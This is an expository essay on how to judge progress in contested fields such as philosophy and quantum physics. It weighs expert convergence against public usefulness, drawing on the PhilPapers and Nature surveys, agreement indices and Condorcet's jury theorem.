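# Judging progress in contested research fields: expert convergence or public usefulness

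## What progress means in a contested field

A contested field is a research field whose members disagree deeply about answers, about which problems matter, or about what would count as a solution. This disagreement makes it hard for outsiders, and often insiders too, to tell whether the field is making progress. Philosophy is the usual example, but the foundations of physics and AI safety, the research and practice that aim to prevent harm from AI systems, also qualify.

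People who judge such fields tend to use one of two standards. On the convergence standard, a field progresses to the extent that its experts come to agree on true answers to its main questions. On the usefulness standard, a field progresses to the extent that its work helps people outside it with problems they have reason to care about. The choice matters to those who fund research. In *Scientific Progress*, the philosopher Dellsén sees the point of the whole debate as judging which research is worth doing and valuable enough to spend public money on. The American senator William Proxmire made such judgments publicly from 1975 to 1988. As Choi recounts in *Progress in Science*, he gave "Golden Fleece Awards" to federal projects he thought wasteful, and scientific research was a frequent target.

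### Change for the better

A field changes whenever its members take up a new theory or drop an old topic, but it progresses only if its later state is better than its earlier one by some standard. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Scientific Progress* (2002) defines progress this way.

Dellsén thinks it is a mistake to judge a field's progress by whether its members are getting closer to their own aims. His example is a friend who is trying to ruin his own health. If you hide the friend's cigarettes, bring him good food and take him for walks, his health improves, and it is natural to call that progress even though it defeats his aim. Likewise, scientists who set out to subordinate most of humanity and succeeded would have achieved their aim without making any progress worth funding. Choi keeps the link between progress and aims but requires the aims to be good. The two views lead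 to much the same conclusion about contested fields, which is that researchers cannot show that their field is progressing merely by hitting targets they set for themselves.

Philosophers of science usually limit the subject to cognitive progress, meaning improvement in what a field's members know or understand. They treat better funding and instruments as aids to progress, and new technology or a healthier population as its consequences. This division is reasonable, but it is not neutral between the two standards, because anyone who thinks cognitive progress is the only kind that matters has already ruled out public usefulness as a definition of progress.

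### Constituting, promoting and indicating progress

Some events constitute progress because they are themselves improvements. Others promote it by making a later improvement more likely, and others only indicate it, by giving evidence that an improvement has happened or is on its way. Dellsén, Lawler and Norton, in *Thinking about Progress*, give the example of a mathematical framework that lets physicists write down a new theory. The framework promotes progress, and its value for progress depends on whether physicists go on to develop the theory. Accepting the better theory constitutes progress, because it would be valuable even if nothing further came of it. Citation counts are at best indicators, since a heavily cited paper has influenced its field but may have made it worse.

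Whether a field has progressed depends on what progress is, and philosophers of science have four main answers. The first is that a field progresses when the theories its members accept get closer to the truth, which depends on how informative the theories are as well as how accurate. "The Earth is a sphere" is strictly false, but it is closer to the truth than "the Earth is not flat", which is true but uninformative. The second answer, which goes back to Thomas Kuhn and Larry Laudan, is that a field progresses when its unsolved problems become fewer or less important. The research tradition, meaning the shared assumptions and methods of a group of researchers, determines what counts as a problem and what counts as a solution. The third, from Alexander Bird, is that progress is the accumulation of knowledge, so a lucky guess made without good evidence does not count even if it is true. Dellsén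 has proposed a fourth, that a field progresses when understanding increases, meaning that people become better able to explain or predict something correctly, whether or not they could justify the explanation at the time.

Neither expert agreement nor public benefit is part of any of these definitions. Progress still indirectly requires some agreement, because an isolated scientist's discovery doesn't count until enough of the community shares the improvement. Nobody has worked out exactly how much of the community is enough.

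### Each standard as a definition and as a sign

In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* (2014), the philosopher Chalmers measures progress by "collective convergence to the truth" and finds much less of it in philosophy than in the hard sciences. *Are Philosophers Absurd?* (2026) starts from the same lack of convergence on the big questions, which people usually use to define and judge a field.

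The convergence standard, held as a definition, equates progress with growing agreement on true answers. The best argument for this definition is based on what knowledge requires. Suppose a philosopher has the right answer about free will, but half of her equally able and well-informed colleagues reject it. Many philosophers who study knowledge think that so much dissent makes her belief unjustified. If they are right, neither she nor anyone else knows the answer, so on Bird's account the field has made no progress on that question.

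As Dellsén and colleagues point out, this argument works only if progress requires knowledge, and then only on some theories of what justifies a belief. If progress means getting closer to the truth, a field can progress while agreement falls. Suppose a hundred researchers all accept a theory that captures 40 percent of the truth about its topic, and ten of them switch to a rival that captures 80 percent. The average across the hundred researchers rises from 40 to 44 percent, even though they no longer all agree.

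The convergence standard is easier to defend as a sign of progress than as a definition of it. As a sign, growing agreement is evidence that a field is improving, whatever improvement consists in. This evidence can mislead, because experts can agree on a mistake and a minority can be right for decades. Chalmers specifies convergence "to the truth" because convergence on a falsehood would be regress. But an outsider can see how many experts agree and usually cannot check whether they are right, so in practice even someone who defines progress as convergence to the truth ends up using agreement as a sign that the experts are right.

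The usefulness standard also has a weaker and a stronger version. Nicholas Rescher understood scientific progress as growing success in applications and control, and Heather Douglas as a growing capacity to predict, control, manipulate and intervene. Philip Kitcher's "pragmatic progress", the subject of a lecture at Temple University, is a similar idea, in which people make progress by solving some of the problems of their present state. But greater control doesn't always benefit people. A more destructive weapon, for example, increases somebody's power to intervene in the world. The usefulness standard therefore needs to require also that research help people with problems they have reason to care about.

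The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that definitions like Rescher's and Douglas's turn scientific progress into technological progress. A defender could accept this for a field like cancer medicine, since few people would say it was progressing if patients never did any better, but it is much harder to accept for cosmology.

Usefulness needs a different argument to count as a sign of progress. Scientific realists, who think that successful theories describe the world roughly as it is, argue that the success of science would be a miracle if its theories were nowhere near true. On this view, a working application is evidence that a theory is closer to the truth. Critics point to theories that worked but were wrong. For example, chemists once explained burning by phlogiston, a substance that burning things supposedly gave off, and the theory had some successful applications before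 they replaced it with one based on oxygen.

### Answers, problems and solutions

The familiar kind of disagreement is about answers. Two camps agree on the question and on what evidence would settle it, but do not yet have enough of that evidence. Experts may also disagree about problem weighting, which is how much each problem counts toward a field's overall progress, or about the solution criterion, which is the test an answer must pass for a problem to count as solved.

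Philosophers can disagree about what counts as solving a problem. Daniel Stoljar, for example, argues that philosophers solved W. V. Quine's problem about meaning when they came to agree that facts about behaviour do not determine all the facts about meaning. Others, including Chalmers and Peter van Inwagen, find such negative answers disappointing because they leave open what does determine the facts about meaning. The two sides could agree about everything philosophers have established so far and still disagree about whether the problem is solved.

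Disputes of these last two kinds make a field much harder to judge, partly for a reason found in a traditional picture of scientific argument that Laudan described and criticised. *An Alternative to the Traditional Model?* (Lugg, 1986) sets out this picture as a hierarchy. On this picture, scientists who disagree about facts appeal to the methods they share, and those who disagree about methods appeal to the aims they share. If they disagree about aims, they have nothing further to appeal to, and disputes over which problems matter or what a solution must achieve are at or near that level.

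Laudan thought such disputes could be resolved, since critics can argue that an aim is unreachable or that it conflicts with work its own defenders admire. Lugg doubts that scientists appeal to higher levels of the hierarchy much at all. He thinks they mostly argue back and forth, borrowing from each other until their views are closer. On either account the dispute may end, but until it does nobody has a neutral standard for judging progress.

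People who agree on which problems a field has solved can still disagree about how much progress it has made. Suppose a field has three problems and its members have solved two. The work is two-thirds done if all three count equally, but only one-sixth done if the remaining problem matters ten times as much as either of the others. Neither figure rests on a factual error. On the problem-solving account, researchers can even make progress by deciding that a problem never mattered, as Newton's followers did with the worry about how gravity could act at a distance. Disagreement over what counts as a solution causes the same difficulty. Dellsén and colleagues observe that if each philosopher's own criteria decide what counts as solved, a lenient philosopher can truly say that philosophy has made a lot of progress, while a stricter colleague who used the same words would be saying something false.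 *Does Philosophy Make Less Progress than Other Academic Fields?* (2024) leaves its title question open, arguing that no objective measure is yet fit for comparing whole fields.

Natural scientists have these disputes too. In *Disagreement and Values in Science*, Ward divides their arguments about what makes a theory good into those over which criteria count, how much weight each deserves, and what each means in a particular case. In a survey by Samuel Schindler that Ward cites, 48 percent of natural scientists agreed that it is unacceptable for a theory to conflict with any of the relevant data, and 44 percent disagreed.

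### The case of quantum mechanics

Quantum mechanics, the physics of very small objects, rates differently under the two standards. Physicists wrote down its equations about a century ago, and makers of computer chips and medical scanners now rely on them. Few theories have passed so many experimental tests. Judged by usefulness, it is one of the clearest successes in research.

Physicists disagree about what the equations describe. They represent a particle by a wavefunction, a mathematical expression from which they calculate the probability of each possible result of a measurement. Before the measurement, the wavefunction can cover many positions at once. Afterwards the particle is in one place, a change that physicists call collapse. They have several incompatible accounts of what is going on, which they call interpretations.

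In 2025 the journal *Nature* asked researchers which interpretation of quantum mechanics they preferred. It emailed more than 15,000 researchers whose recent papers involved quantum mechanics and also invited people at a centenary meeting on the German island of Heligoland (Gibney, 2025, *What Does Quantum Mechanics Say about Reality?*). The 1,101 replies represent a response rate of about 7 percent at best, and people with strong views about interpretation may have been more likely to reply, so the results are a rough guide to opinion in the profession.

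| Interpretation | Main idea | Share of respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Copenhagen | A particle has no definite properties until an observer, who belongs to the separate classical world, measures it | 36% |
| Epistemic approaches | The wavefunction represents information and no physical thing | 17% |
| Many worlds | The wavefunction is real and never collapses; it branches into a separate world for each outcome | 15% |
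| Pilot wave (Bohm and de Broglie) | Particles always have definite paths, and a wave guides them | 7% |
| Spontaneous collapse | The wavefunction collapses by itself, without any measurement | 4% |
| Relational | Quantum states describe only relations between systems | 4% |

*Nature* later issued a correction because the survey had wrongly grouped many worlds with another interpretation, "consistent histories", though only three respondents wrote that they preferred consistent histories. Only 24 percent of respondents thought their favoured interpretation was correct. The others called it adequate, or just the best or most useful they knew of.

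Even the 36 percent who chose Copenhagen disagree about what the wavefunction is. Among them, 29 percent said it represents something real and 63 percent said it is only information about likely results. Of the 1,014 people across all camps who answered that question, 47 percent called the wavefunction a mathematical tool, 36 percent a partial or complete representation of reality, and 8 percent a description of our beliefs. Younger researchers don't seem to be settling the matter either. CERN Courier's *The measurement problem, measured* (2025) breaks the answers down by career stage and finds a diversity of views at every stage.

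This disagreement is partly about answers and partly about which questions are meaningful. Scientific American's *Physicists Can't Agree on What Quantum Mechanics Says about Reality*, a reprint of the *Nature* article, includes a survey question about the double-slit experiment, in which physicists send electrons towards a screen with two slits. Asked whether an unobserved electron goes through both slits, 31 percent said yes, 14 percent said no, and 48 percent said the question was meaningless. Yet 86 percent of all respondents thought it valuable to look for a physical or intuitive interpretation of the mathematics.

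Researchers also disagree about what would count as a solution. The interpretations broadly predict the same results, so the usual test, fit with experiment, has not yet shown which is right, though 58 percent expect that experiments will eventually help. Niels Bohr and Albert Einstein already disagreed about what the test should be. Ward, following the philosopher Ernan McMullin, reads Bohr as caring more about successful prediction and Einstein as caring more about whether the theory fitted the rest of physics.

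Physics has so far failed the convergence standard on the interpretation of quantum mechanics. But physicists all do the same calculations, and they agree almost completely on what a given experiment will show. Whether physics as a whole fails the standard depends on whether the meaning of quantum mechanics is one of its big questions. Chalmers considers the suggestion that it is really a philosophical question that happens to arise inside a hard science. Anyone who decides this is choosing how much weight to give each problem, and that choice settles much of the verdict before any answers are counted.

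Practical success does not help physicists choose an interpretation either. A working chip is some evidence that the equations are at least nearly right, but it does not favor Copenhagen over many worlds, because the chip would work in both cases. Hartmut Neven, the founder of Google Quantum AI, argued in 2024 that the speed of the company's Willow quantum chip lends credence to parallel universes, but that speed equally supports any rival interpretation that predicts the same computation.

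Experts in the field do not agree on whether their disagreement is a failure. At the Heligoland meeting, the physicist Carlton Caves called it "just embarrassing" that physicists have no story to tell people about what reality is. Elise Crull, a philosopher of physics, thinks the arguments over interpretation are leading to progress.

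## How convergence among experts is measured

Measuring convergence means comparing how much a field's experts agreed at one time and at a later time. In *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers sets out a way to do this and concludes that philosophers have not achieved "large collective convergence to the truth" on their big questions.

### Chalmers's measure

Chalmers defines a field's big questions at a given time as those its members would then call big. His examples for philosophy include how the mind relates to the body, whether there is a god and whether we have free will. He measures convergence over a period as the increase in agreement on whichever answer is most popular when the period ends. The convergence must be collective, so a philosopher or school that reaches the truth without persuading everyone else does not count. It is large only if it matches the convergence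 in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology on their own big questions over the same period. Chalmers excludes the social and cognitive sciences from the comparison because they have arguably converged less.

A measure of expert convergence must use the questions that were big at the start of the period. People call a question big partly because they disagree about it, and they tend to stop listing it once they agree. A list of today's big questions would therefore leave out a field's successes and make almost any field look stuck.

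Chalmers infers truth from agreement by assuming that scientists who agree are at least as likely to be right as philosophers who agree. Since many accepted theories have later turned out to be false, he suggests posing each question as a choice between a few broad options, so that scientists only need to have settled on the right family of theories. Smith's *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (2024) examines the separate question of whether agreement among philosophers would be a reliable sign of truth at all.

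Chalmers thinks philosophers have made several kinds of progress, including better arguments and agreement on many smaller points. If they have been moving toward the truth, he suggests, the share of them with true beliefs about the big questions of 1809 may have risen by 10 to 20 percent between 1809 and 2009. His complaint is that scientists have done much better.

To measure convergence properly, Chalmers would need surveys of philosophers from 1809 and 1909, along with matching surveys of mathematicians, physicists and other scientists. Nobody ran such surveys, so he compares two old lists of problems as a partial substitute. David Hilbert published 23 problems for mathematicians in 1900, and by the time Chalmers wrote, they had clearly solved about ten and partly solved seven. Bertrand Russell published *The Problems of Philosophy* in 1912, and philosophers have not reached universal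 agreement on any of the problems in it. The lists are not well matched, since Hilbert was setting tasks for researchers and Russell was introducing beginners to the subject. But the gap is large, and I doubt a fairer pair of lists would close it.

The choice of period also affects the result. In the seventeenth century physics was part of philosophy, so measuring convergence from then might mean crediting philosophers with what physicists later settled. Chalmers would start after physics separated from philosophy. Psychology, linguistics and economics separated later, but he thinks the questions they resolved were only a small fraction of philosophy's big questions.

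### The PhilPapers surveys

The best data on what philosophers believe come from two surveys that David Bourget and Chalmers ran through PhilPapers, an online database of philosophy. In 2009 they wrote to about 2,000 philosophers at 99 leading departments in North America, Europe and Australasia, most of them in the English-speaking analytic tradition. About 47 percent (931 people) replied. Each of the 30 questions offered two to four answers. Philosophers could accept an answer, lean toward it, or give another response, such as saying that the question was too unclear.

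Only the view that there is an external world and we can know about it had more than 80 percent support. Atheism, scientific realism and the existence of a priori knowledge (knowledge that does not depend on experience) each had more than 70 percent. Three more views had more than 60 percent. On the other 23 questions, the leading view had less than 60 percent. Chalmers names eight of the 30 questions as clear examples of big questions from the past, and only two of these had a leading view above 60 percent.

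For 2020, Bourget and Chalmers widened the survey to 7,685 philosophers around the world, and 1,785 of them (23 percent) completed it. They kept the original 30 questions and added 70. Most of the new questions went to only some respondents, though anyone could choose to answer them all.

The question about God shows how much measured agreement depends on who counts as an expert. In the 2020 survey, 67 percent of philosophers accepted or leaned toward atheism and 19 percent toward theism. But among specialists in the philosophy of religion who took a side, 78 percent were theists, compared with 17 percent of everyone else who took a side. The specialists may know the arguments best, or they may have chosen the specialty because they already believed in God, and the survey cannot show which. Anyone measuring agreement about God therefore has to decide whose opinion to count, just as anyone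 surveying AI researchers about risk has to decide who is an expert on risk.

The choice of questions also matters. Bourget and Chalmers wanted multiple-choice questions that at least half the philosophers would recognise. They could not find suitable ones from non-Western or non-analytic traditions, so they included none. The order of the questions can also affect the answers. One question asked whether to switch a runaway trolley onto a side track, where it would kill one person instead of five. Another asked whether to push a man off a bridge to save the five. Among philosophers who took a side on the first question, 89 percent would switch the trolley when the two questions came in one order, and 78 percent in the other. The effect was much weaker or absent in most of the other pairs they examined.

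### What changed between 2009 and 2020

The 2020 survey reached a much wider group than the first, so Bourget and Chalmers made a separate comparison using 100 departments like those in the first survey. Of the 2,407 philosophers in these departments, 648 replied.

| Question | Answer | 2009 | 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| External world | It exists and we can know about it | 82% | 83% |
| God | Atheism | 73% | 74% |
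| Science | Scientific realism | 75% | 74% |
| Free will | Compatibilism: we can be free even if earlier causes determine what we do | 59% | 63% |
| Morality | Moral realism: there are moral facts | 56% | 60% |
| Mind | Physicalism: the mind is physical | 57% | 57% |
| Laws of nature | Non-Humean: laws are more than regular patterns of events | 57% | 48% |
| Logic | Classical logic | 52% | 40% |

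All seven views that had more than 60 percent support in 2009 still did in 2020, and compatibilism had also passed that mark. Otherwise there was no general movement toward agreement. On 29 of the 30 questions with figures for both years, the leading answer in 2020 had gained support since 2009 in 13 cases and lost it in 16.

Some of those losses are probably not real. In 2020 philosophers could more easily endorse several answers, and for this comparison Bourget and Chalmers counted such replies as "other". On logic, the "other" share rose from 33 to 43 percent, which accounts for most of the fall in support for classical logic. The response rate also dropped from 47 to 27 percent, so a change of two or three points may be due only to different people replying.

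To reduce these problems, they calculated a "swing", which measures how each answer's support changed relative to the average support for all the named answers. The largest swing was 7.5 points away from invariantism, the view that the standards for knowing something stay the same in every context. Eleven years is a short time in philosophy, and none of the swings was close to large enough to settle a question.

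In 2020 Bourget and Chalmers also asked philosophers whether there is any progress in philosophy. About 47 percent said "a little", 42 percent said "a lot" and 4 percent said "none". Chalmers had written earlier that almost anyone deeply involved in philosophy would agree that it makes some progress but less than science. Keren argues in *Disagreement, Progress, and the Goal of Philosophy* that these answers do not support Chalmers, since nearly as many philosophers chose "a lot" as "a little". But the question made no comparison with science, so a philosopher could answer "a lot" and still think that physics has made far more progress.

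Keren's main argument is that if philosophy has a primary goal, it is to understand philosophical problems, and people can come to understand a problem much better without agreeing on its answer. Many philosophers share his view of the goal. When the survey asked for the most important aim of philosophy and allowed more than one choice, 56 percent chose understanding and 42 percent chose truth or knowledge. Chalmers agrees that understanding is worth having, but he thinks philosophers who settle for it are lowering their ambitions, because many of them entered the field looking for answers. Keren could accept every figure in the surveys, because he denies only that they show a lack of progress.

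### Turning answers into a number

To say how much a field has converged, we need a single number for how far its members agree. A simple one is the chance that two randomly chosen experts give the same answer. To calculate it, square the share of experts who hold each answer and add up the squares:

*A* = *p*₁² + *p*₂² + … + *p*ₙ²

In a field split 60 to 40, *A* is 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52. If the majority grows to 80 percent, *A* rises to 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68.

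This index does not show which answer people agree on. If there are two answers and support for one grows from 40 to 60 percent, the majority has changed sides, but *A* is 0.52 before and after. The index also depends on how many answers are available. Two people who choose at random will agree half the time if there are two answers, but only a quarter of the time if there are four.

In the preprint of *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?*, Chalmers suggests measuring convergence with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance. Alpha is 1 − *D*ₒ/*D*ₑ, where *D*ₒ is how often pairs of people disagree and *D*ₑ is how often they would disagree by chance. If 30 percent of pairs disagree and chance would produce 50 percent, alpha is 1 − 0.3/0.5 = 0.4. Full agreement gives 1. Alpha can also weight disagreements by size, so that two close answers count as a smaller disagreement. Chalmers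 would consider setting negative values to zero and squaring the result, so that a field gets more credit for approaching consensus. A rise from 79 to 99 percent would then count for more than a rise from 40 to 60 percent, though both are 20 points.

Whichever formula we use, we have to decide how to count people who reject all the options. On the free will question, if we leave out everyone who answered "other", *A* for the comparable departments rises from 0.53 in 2009 to 0.57 in 2020. If we keep them in and assume that each of them disagrees with everybody, *A* rises from 0.38 to 0.42. The increase is 0.04 either way, but the choice about "other" changes the index by about 0.15, nearly four times as much.

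A worse problem, which no formula based on shares can fix, is that measured agreement can rise without anyone changing their mind. If 60 of a field's 100 experts accept a theory and 40 reject it, 30 of the dissenters might then leave, perhaps because they cannot get jobs or are tired of losing arguments. The majority would then be 60 out of 70, or 86 percent, and *A* would rise from 0.52 to about 0.76. That is a bigger increase than if 20 dissenters had been persuaded.

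In philosophy, a change in who answers a survey can slightly shift the overall result. Bourget and Chalmers compared the answers of people who took part in both surveys and found that most swings were under two points, so philosophers seldom change their views. Much of the change in departments came from younger members who had not taken the first survey. Support for a priori knowledge rose slightly across the comparable departments, from 71 to 75 percent, but fell from 74 to 72 percent among people who answered both times. Anyone who treats convergence as evidence that arguments are changing minds should therefore follow the same people over time and find out who left and why.

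### Agreement that surveys miss

Some philosophers think the surveys make their field look more divided than it is. According to Dellsén and colleagues, Herman Cappelen (*Disagreement in Philosophy*, 2017) criticises both the PhilPapers method and the pessimistic conclusion Chalmers draws from the results. Frances, in *Extensive Philosophical Agreement and Progress*, blames the disagreement entirely on the choice of questions. He thinks physicists could easily write 30 questions that would divide their own field just as badly.

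According to Frances, philosophers agree on thousands of substantive claims. Some are so familiar that philosophers no longer notice them, such as that nobody can know something false, or that a belief can be reasonable and still be wrong. Others are about which objections are serious. For example, philosophers have known for centuries that if mind and body are separate substances, it is hard to explain how they interact. Philosophers also agree on conditional claims. A philosopher who denies that anyone knows anything can still accept that if there is knowledge, some of it is a priori. Frances has since listed 200 facts that he thinks virtually all philosophers know and other people do not, a list mentioned in Daily Nous' *progress in philosophy*.

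Frances's estimate that more than 90 percent of philosophers would accept many of these claims is a guess, and there is reason for caution about it. Philosophers often treat it as settled that knowledge is more than justified true belief, meaning a true belief held for good reasons. Chalmers himself cites this as a smaller question on which philosophers have largely converged. But in 2020, 24 percent of the roughly 1,000 philosophers asked how to analyse knowledge accepted or leaned toward justified true belief. Some may have had a refined version in mind, but philosophers still seem to judge what their colleagues agree on less reliably than Frances's argument requires.

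The comparison with physics also doesn't address Chalmers's main point. He expects researchers in any field to disagree about today's big questions, so he asks what happened to the big questions of a century ago. Frances largely agrees with him there, conceding that philosophers in 2015 rarely knew the answers to the questions that occupied philosophers in 1915, and that this is clearly not true of physics, chemistry or biology.

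In Scientific American's *Philosophy Has Made Plenty of Progress*, Tim Maudlin makes the related objection that philosophers do converge, but the few who hold out get much more attention than the many who agree. This is a good reason to distrust impressions of the field formed by reading its journals, since agreement gives people little to write about. The objection is weaker against a survey, which counts a famous dissenter once, like everybody else. The 2009 survey still found no large majority on most of its questions.

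Cappelen also doubts that progress needs convergence. He compares philosophers to people searching a haystack for a gold coin. Once one of them finds it, the group can say it has found the coin, and in the same way, once one philosopher knows a truth, philosophers collectively know it. Chalmers agrees that an individual can sometimes know something that equally able colleagues deny. But he thinks a community divided over an answer does not collectively know it, except perhaps when the others defer to the person who does. Philosophers rarely defer in this way, and *Are Philosophers Absurd?* points out that they are highly suspicious of taking other experts' word for things. I think this is why the coin comparison fails. Everyone in the search party can recognise a gold coin, but a philosopher who announces the truth about free will must still convince colleagues that it is the truth.

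### Old problems under the same name

Stoljar objects that philosophers have solved many of the old big questions and then replaced them with new ones under the same names. Dellsén and colleagues call these replacements "successor problems". If we mistake a successor for the original, philosophers seem to have been stuck on one problem for centuries.

Stoljar's main example is the mind-body problem. In the seventeenth century, René Descartes took matter to be extension, meaning that to be physical is simply to take up space. He argued that extension could not produce thinking, so the mind must be something separate. The argument works only if we understand matter well enough to know that it could not produce thought. After Descartes's death, scientists and philosophers came to believe that matter fills space and may have properties nobody knows about yet. His argument then no longer gave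 them a reason to think the mind was not physical, which Stoljar counts as solving Descartes's problem.

Philosophers today use the same name for a different question. In 1982 Frank Jackson argued that a person could know everything the physical sciences can teach us and still not know certain facts about perception and sensation. Unlike Descartes's question, which was about thought in general, Jackson's is about the experience of seeing or feeling, and it does not assume that matter is extension. Philosophers still disagree about it. Stoljar thinks that many other old problems, including the kind he calls boundary problems, have had similar histories, and that there is wide agreement on how to solve them.

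Chalmers's definition allows for this because it concerns the questions that were big at the start of the period. The exact wording of those questions remains in dispute. Philosophers have answered whether thought could be a product of extension, but when the question is how the mind relates to the body, the leading answer had 57 percent support in 2020. Chalmers prefers broad questions with a few exhaustive options, which makes it easier to treat an old problem and its successor as the same question. Stoljar ties each question closely to its author's assumptions, and someone who took this approach far enough could count a problem as solved whenever philosophers stopped sharing those assumptions.

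A fair comparison would word the scientific questions just as narrowly, which would also give physicists credit for the many old assumptions they have dropped. Chalmers accepts that philosophers have settled some of their old big questions, perhaps including whether certain forms of idealism are viable, but he thinks scientists have settled a larger proportion of theirs. Stoljar's claim that philosophers have solved reasonably many is compatible with this view.

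## When agreement among experts is evidence of truth

Agreement is evidence for an answer only if experts are more likely to agree on it when it is true than when it is false. The jury theorem, which the French mathematician Condorcet published in 1785, is the best-known account of when a majority is a good guide to the truth.

### Condorcet's jury theorem

Suppose a question has two possible answers, and each member of a group has the same probability, *p*, of choosing the right one. If *p* is above 0.5 and the members judge independently, the majority is more likely to be right than any single member, and its chance of being right approaches 1 as the group grows. If *p* is below 0.5, that chance falls toward zero as the group grows.

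Take three experts who are each right 60 percent of the time. The chance that all three are right is 0.6³, or 0.216. The chance that exactly two are right is 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 0.432, since any one of the three could be the one who is wrong. Adding these gives the majority a 65 percent chance of being right. For any odd number of experts, *n*, the formula is:

P(majority right) = Σ C(*n*, *k*) *p*ᵏ (1 − *p*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, summed over every *k* greater than *n*/2

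Here *k* is the number of experts who are right, and C(*n*, *k*) is the number of ways to pick *k* people from *n*.

| Number of experts | Majority right if each is right 60% of the time | Majority right if each is right 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 3 | 65% | 35% |
| 11 | 75% | 25% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

In the group of 101, about 61 experts will be right on average, and the number will rarely drop as low as 50.

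The theorem has two conditions, independence and competence. Independence means that no expert's answer depends on another's. Competence means only that experts are more likely than not to be right. As Smith points out, a philosopher can be creative and rigorous and still lack competence in this sense, because people can use great skill to defend something false. Later versions relax the conditions a little. For example, the experts need not be equally reliable, as long as their average chance of being right is above 50 percent.

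Under the same assumptions, we can calculate how much a given split should count. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the odds in favour of the majority's answer are (*p*/(1 − *p*))ᵐ, where *m* is the number of votes by which it leads. If each expert is right 60 percent of the time, a split of 61 to 40 gives odds of 1.5²¹, or about 5,000 to 1. Hardly anyone would put that much trust in such a split among philosophers, and rightly so, because the calculation assumes that the experts are competent and independent. We cannot tell from the split whether they are competent, because either 61 of the 101 experts are right or only 40 are.

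### When experts copy one another

Smith gives the extreme case of a group of 100 in which 99 people believe something only because the hundredth does. Their unanimous opinion is no more likely to be right than that one person's.

Partial copying does less harm, but it can still make a majority much less reliable. Suppose 99 experts belong to 11 schools of nine, and everyone in a school adopts the view of its head. If the heads judge independently and each is right 60 percent of the time, the majority of the 99 is right about 75 percent of the time. With three schools of 33, it is right about 65 percent of the time. If all 99 experts judged independently with the same accuracy, the majority would be right about 98 percent of the time. A survey that counted all 99 as independent would therefore make the evidence look much stronger than it is.

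Experts can talk to each other and still be independent. Jeremy Waldron, whom Smith cites, thinks independence is lost when one person chooses an answer just because another did. Someone who hears a colleague's argument and finds it convincing is still using her own judgement. David Estlund has shown that a group can even have opinion leaders whom others sometimes follow, which has the same effect as making the group smaller.

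Smith thinks philosophers do fairly well on independence, since they seldom defer to leading figures and journals want original work. But she also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who observed that most of his peers at Oxford believed in the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most of his generation at Harvard did not. The distinction separates statements true by meaning alone from those that depend on how the world is. Smith uses Cohen's observation to show how early philosophers become attached to a view. It is also a reason to doubt their independence, because if students pick up such views from their departments, there may be fewer separate opinions than there are philosophers.

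Experts who never speak to each other can also reach the same wrong conclusion if they rely on the same bad evidence. Smith imagines jurors who reason flawlessly but convict an innocent person because the real criminal planted the evidence. She treats this as a failure of competence. Adding jurors would not help, nor would adding scientists who used the same faulty data.

### Smith's case against agreement in philosophy

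Since Smith accepts that philosophers are independent enough, her argument is about competence. It has two premises:

1. For many philosophical questions, we have no good reason to think that philosophers' average chance of being right is above 50 percent.
2. If we have no good reason to think this about a group, its agreement on the question is uninformative.

She concludes that on many questions, agreement among philosophers gives us no reason, even a weak one, to believe what they agree on.

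Her evidence about competence comes from research on myside bias, the tendency to look for and judge evidence in ways that favour what one already believes. In 1979 the psychologists Lord, Ross and Lepper showed people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other that it does not. Supporters and opponents of the death penalty each found the study that favoured their own side more convincing. People also tend to think of arguments for their own side and to seek out sources that will support it. Intelligence does not seem to protect them. Several studies found no correlation between intelligence and myside bias, although nearly all the participants were university students.

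A philosopher with this bias will probably keep the answer she starts with, so its effect on her reliability depends on whether that answer is right. Most philosophers presumably believed in an external world before they studied the question, so if there is one, the bias helps them. On most other questions, Smith expects starting opinions to be mixed, which would leave average competence near 50 percent, though nobody can check this without already knowing the answers.

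Smith considers whether agreement might be better evidence on abstract or narrow questions. People have strong convictions about God and the good life before they study philosophy, but few have any about the rules of modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. She does not put much weight on this, because students, such as those at Oxford and Harvard, form early attachments to abstract views too. Some philosophers do abandon views that made them famous. Frank Jackson, for instance, later rejected his 1982 argument about sensation. Smith replies that a bias is only a tendency, and that such changes of mind are rare, as we would expect if the bias is real.

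But her claim that agreement is uninformative goes too far. Suppose an onlooker thinks it equally likely that 101 independent experts are each right 60 percent of the time or 40 percent of the time. The majority's answer then gives the onlooker no evidence, since the two cases cancel out. If she is instead 70 percent confident in the higher figure, the majority has about a 69 percent chance of being right (0.7 × 0.98 + 0.3 × 0.02). A million experts would raise this only to 70 percent, because the chance can't exceed her confidence that the experts are competent. So anyone with a slight reason to think that philosophical training helps people find the truth also has a slight reason to believe what philosophers agree on.

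Myside bias also makes changes of opinion more informative than a majority that has always existed. If people tend to keep the views they started with, a large majority may only reflect how they grew up. When many people abandon a view they once held, something has overcome that bias, which may have been fashion but may also have been a good argument. Smith's argument therefore weakens the evidence from a single survey more than the evidence from convergence over time, which is what Chalmers wants to measure.

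### Why scientists' agreement may count for more

If myside bias affects everyone, Smith's argument seems to undermine science too. She accepts that scientists are no less biased than philosophers, but thinks the way they work limits the effects. Philosophers often disagree about what counts as evidence, such as whether an intuition about an imaginary case does, so they have more room to favour evidence that suits them. Scientists can also settle many more of their questions by collecting data. In the eighteenth century, for example, Antoine Lavoisier and others carried out increasingly sophisticated experiments on burning. Many defenders of phlogiston revised the theory to fit the results, but by the early 1800s they could no longer make it fit.

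This example only partly supports Smith's view. Experiments eventually overcame the chemists' bias, but before that, chemists who did experiments had largely agreed on a false theory. Data alone did not make their agreement reliable. Their later rejection of phlogiston was better evidence because by then they had done experiments that could have either supported or contradicted the theory.

Smith's reasons also apply to particular questions more than to whole disciplines. No experiment has yet shown which interpretation of quantum mechanics is right, so if most physicists came to favour one now, their agreement might only reflect training or taste. In philosophy, however, logicians usually agree on whether a proof works, and there is little reason to dismiss their agreement. Smith acknowledges that data cannot settle some scientific questions, such as those about the origin of the universe,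 but she considers such questions rarer in science than in philosophy.

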